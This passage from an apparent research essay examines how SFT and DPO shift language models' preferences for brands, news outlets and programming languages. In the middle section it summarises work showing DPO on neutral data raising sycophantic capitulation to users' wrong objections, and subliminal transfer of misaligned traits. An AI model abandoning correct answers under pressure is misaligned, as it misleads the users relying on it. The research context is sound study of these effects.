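Parikh followed the choice through training using three sets of openly released checkpoints. The base models already produced some brands more often when the prompt was phrased as advice. Given "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", the base version of Tülu 3 8B continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples. Given "A well-known web browser is", it continued with Chrome in 10 of 20. Parikh repeated this for the 16 categories in which the panel of 102 models recommended a different brand from the one it named. Advice phrasing made the panel's recommended brand more common in 7 to 10 of these categories, depending on the base model, and less common in at most one.

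Parikh compared the stages of training directly by giving every version the same lists of three brands. Each list included the brand the panel named and the one it picked, in both orders. Parikh began the model's reply with "I'd pick" and measured the picked brand's share of the two brands' combined probability.

| Pipeline | Base model | After SFT | Change from SFT to DPO (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
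| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |

Reinforcement learning then left the share about where it was. In Parikh's census of one-word answers, by contrast, SFT made the largest difference.

The change at DPO can't come from pretraining counts, because DPO doesn't alter the pretraining text. It is also unlikely to come from the brands in the DPO data, because the data rarely mentions any. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used for OLMo 3 and looked at the first brand in each answer to a request for advice in the 26 categories. That brand was the panel's pick in three preferred answers and one rejected answer. The SFT data named the market leader more often than the panel's pick, by 43 to 8 for OLMo 3 and 16 to 2 for Tülu 3, so copying those examples would have favored the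 leader.

The effect extends beyond brands. When OLMo 3 7B was asked to choose a sauce, pesto's share rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup's fell from 72% to 6%.

DPO does not seem to simply push models away from obvious answers. Brands that were less obvious to the base models tended to gain more, but the correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.23, so obviousness explains at most about 5% of the variation. In the 16 categories where the panel picked the same brand that it named, DPO did not reduce that brand's share of recommendations in any of the three pipelines.

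Frequency within a particular kind of text could still play a part. DPO may lead a model to answer more like an expert reviewer, and such reviewers may write about Brooks more often than about Nike. Fortier and colleagues changed a base model's metaphors just by adding a cheerful opening, so a change of voice can bring out different associations from the same pretraining. Testing this for brands would require counting brand mentions in expert reviews separately from those in other text.

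The exact stage is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Parikh sampled answers from OLMo 3 7B instead of reading its probabilities, the share of answers naming the panel's pick rose only from 34% to 36% at DPO, then to 42% after reinforcement learning. OLMo 3.1 32B had already moved toward the panel's picks at SFT when it answered requests for a recommendation directly, without a list. All three pipelines come from one laboratory and share much of their recipe. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, from outside that laboratory, went from 58% as a base model to 79% in its final version, but its developers released no versions in between.

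### How unrelated data could change a pick

Parikh suspects that the change comes from the models that rate the answers in preference data. GPT-4o rated the answers for Tülu 3, and DPO moved Tülu's picks 8 points toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends (90% interval 2 to 14). But Parikh had to take those recommendations from a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. They also probably overlap with other assistants' recommendations, so Tülu may have moved toward what assistants in general recommend.

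Half of OLMo 3's preference pairs use no judge and simply label an answer from Qwen3 32B as better than one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much smaller model. Parikh found no clear movement toward the brands that Qwen3 32B recommends, with changes of −4 and +3 points in the two OLMo models. This doesn't rule out an influence from the Qwen models, because DPO trains on the difference between the two models' answers.

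*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) studies how often models give up a correct answer when a user objects. In OLMo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 DPO preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Training on only the Qwen pairs raised the rate to 35%. Reversing the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, lowered it to 0.6%.

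They explain this with the reward that DPO implies. If one model writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the data is the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Suppose that the trained network extends this difference to brands it never saw in the preference data. Leaving out a setting that scales the size of the change, the odds of Brooks over Nike become

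new odds = old odds × (odds in the large model ÷ odds in the small model).

As an invented example, suppose the student starts with 60% for Nike and 40% for Brooks. The large model gives Nike 70% and Brooks 30%, and the small one gives Nike 95% and Brooks 5%. The large model's odds for Brooks are about eight times the small model's, so the student's probability for Brooks rises from 40% to about 84%, even though both other models give Nike the higher probability. Looking only at which brand the large model rates most likely could therefore miss the effect.

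Other work supports the idea that ordinary-looking data can carry a preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that selected parts of a general preference dataset made several models more sycophantic or misaligned. But nobody has shown that brand picks spread in this way. In the official Tülu 3 8B, DPO slightly reduced sycophancy while changing the brand picks, so the two effects don't always occur together. A direct test would be to reverse the Qwen labels, as Blank and colleagues did, and then measure brand picks.

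### News sources and counts in substitute corpora

Many assistants also choose which articles to show a user. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested whether the source's name affects this choice. (A different Khan studied GPT-4o's country rankings.) They asked twelve post-trained models which of two news articles had higher journalistic standards, when the articles had the same meaning but were labeled with different outlets. Several models consistently favored certain outlets, and the models with strong preferences mostly agreed with one another.

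The team also used real articles about 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models selected, and telling the models not to favor any outlet made little difference. The name itself therefore affects the selection, but the swap doesn't show whether this is because the name is familiar or because of what people have written about the outlet.

A simple association with good journalism is not enough to explain how models rank news outlets. Khan and colleagues counted documents that contain both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten public collections of pretraining text, and the counts did not match the models' rankings. Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high.

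The developers of these models have not published their training text, so the researchers used other collections as substitutes. A mismatch could therefore mean that the substitutes differ from the real data. Kandpal and colleagues found that trivia questions ranked similarly by document count across five large corpora, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. But counts for news outlets varied considerably between collections, so the trivia result may not apply here.

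A larger problem is that even a count in the real training text would give a document accusing an outlet of violating journalistic standards the same weight as one praising it. If writers often mention Fox News to criticize it, a model that learned the text well would rank it low. The mismatch is therefore evidence against one simple measure of association, but the models may still have learned their rankings from how often people praise each outlet. Researchers could test that by counting praise and criticism separately in an open model's training text.

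Other results from the same study are clearer evidence against total mentions as the explanation. When models chose papers for a seminar, they selected those labeled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the topic was medicine, but only 19% if it was computer vision, although the journal's total number of mentions was the same in both cases. Post-training also affects how strongly models favor some outlets over others. In the test with matched articles, the standard deviation of the outlets' selection rates was 19 percentage points for Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and 4 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

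Rarity may still explain why some preferences disappear. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when given the full name, but only 53% when given the account name "@apfactcheck", close to the 50% expected with no preference. Khan and colleagues suggest that the account name may have appeared too rarely in training for the model to connect it with the organization, or that the cause may be how the model splits the name into tokens.

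### Python for projects that suit other languages

Programming languages are a useful comparison because some suit a task better than others. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) chose five projects that they considered poorly suited to Python, such as a trading platform that must respond very quickly, and asked eight models to write the initial code for each. The models ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each received every request 100 times. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript in 8. No model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors.

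The models could often name a more suitable language than the one they used. When asked to list the best languages for the trading platform, seven of the eight put C++ first and the other put Rust first, but seven of the eight mostly wrote it in Python. Across all the projects, a model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of 40 cases. GPT-4o-mini wrote the trading platform in Python every time, but in C++ every time when told to list suitable languages first. It had relevant knowledge that it didn't use by default, like the models that could state two rivers' lengths but misjudged which was longer.

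GPT-3.5-turbo used JavaScript for 99% of its web servers and Python for 96% of its trading platforms. Frequency in context fits this better than the total amount of code in each language, because web servers are a common use of JavaScript. Total amount alone would lead a model to use Python about equally often for every project. Frequency in context could also explain why models recommend different languages from the ones they use. Articles that compare languages for fast trading systems probably favor C++, while text in which someone asks for code and receives it may contain much more Python.

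Twist and colleagues doubt that the amount of Python on the web fully explains how often the models use it. Python did not have the most contributors of any language on GitHub, the largest host of public code, until 2024. An even sample of GitHub should therefore contain a more balanced mix of languages than the models produce. They suspect that the models' developers selected extra Python for the training data or encouraged its use in post-training.

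However, the number of contributors is only a rough guide to the amount of code, and models also learn from tutorials and forum answers. If developers did add extra Python before pretraining, the result would still be a frequency effect, but it would reflect how often Python appears in the training set rather than on the web. A preference that came from post-training would be weaker in the base model or absent from it.

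The study can't separate these causes because it tested no base models and the developers have not disclosed their exact training data. Still, the nearly uniform answers suggest that something strengthened an existing tendency. GPT-4o-mini ran at a temperature of 1, so if it had only matched the language frequencies in its training text, 100 Python programs out of 100 would require nearly all the code in similar contexts to be Python. Researchers could test this better with an open model such as OLMo by counting the languages that follow comparable requests in its pretraining text, then giving the same projects to its base, SFT and DPO versions.
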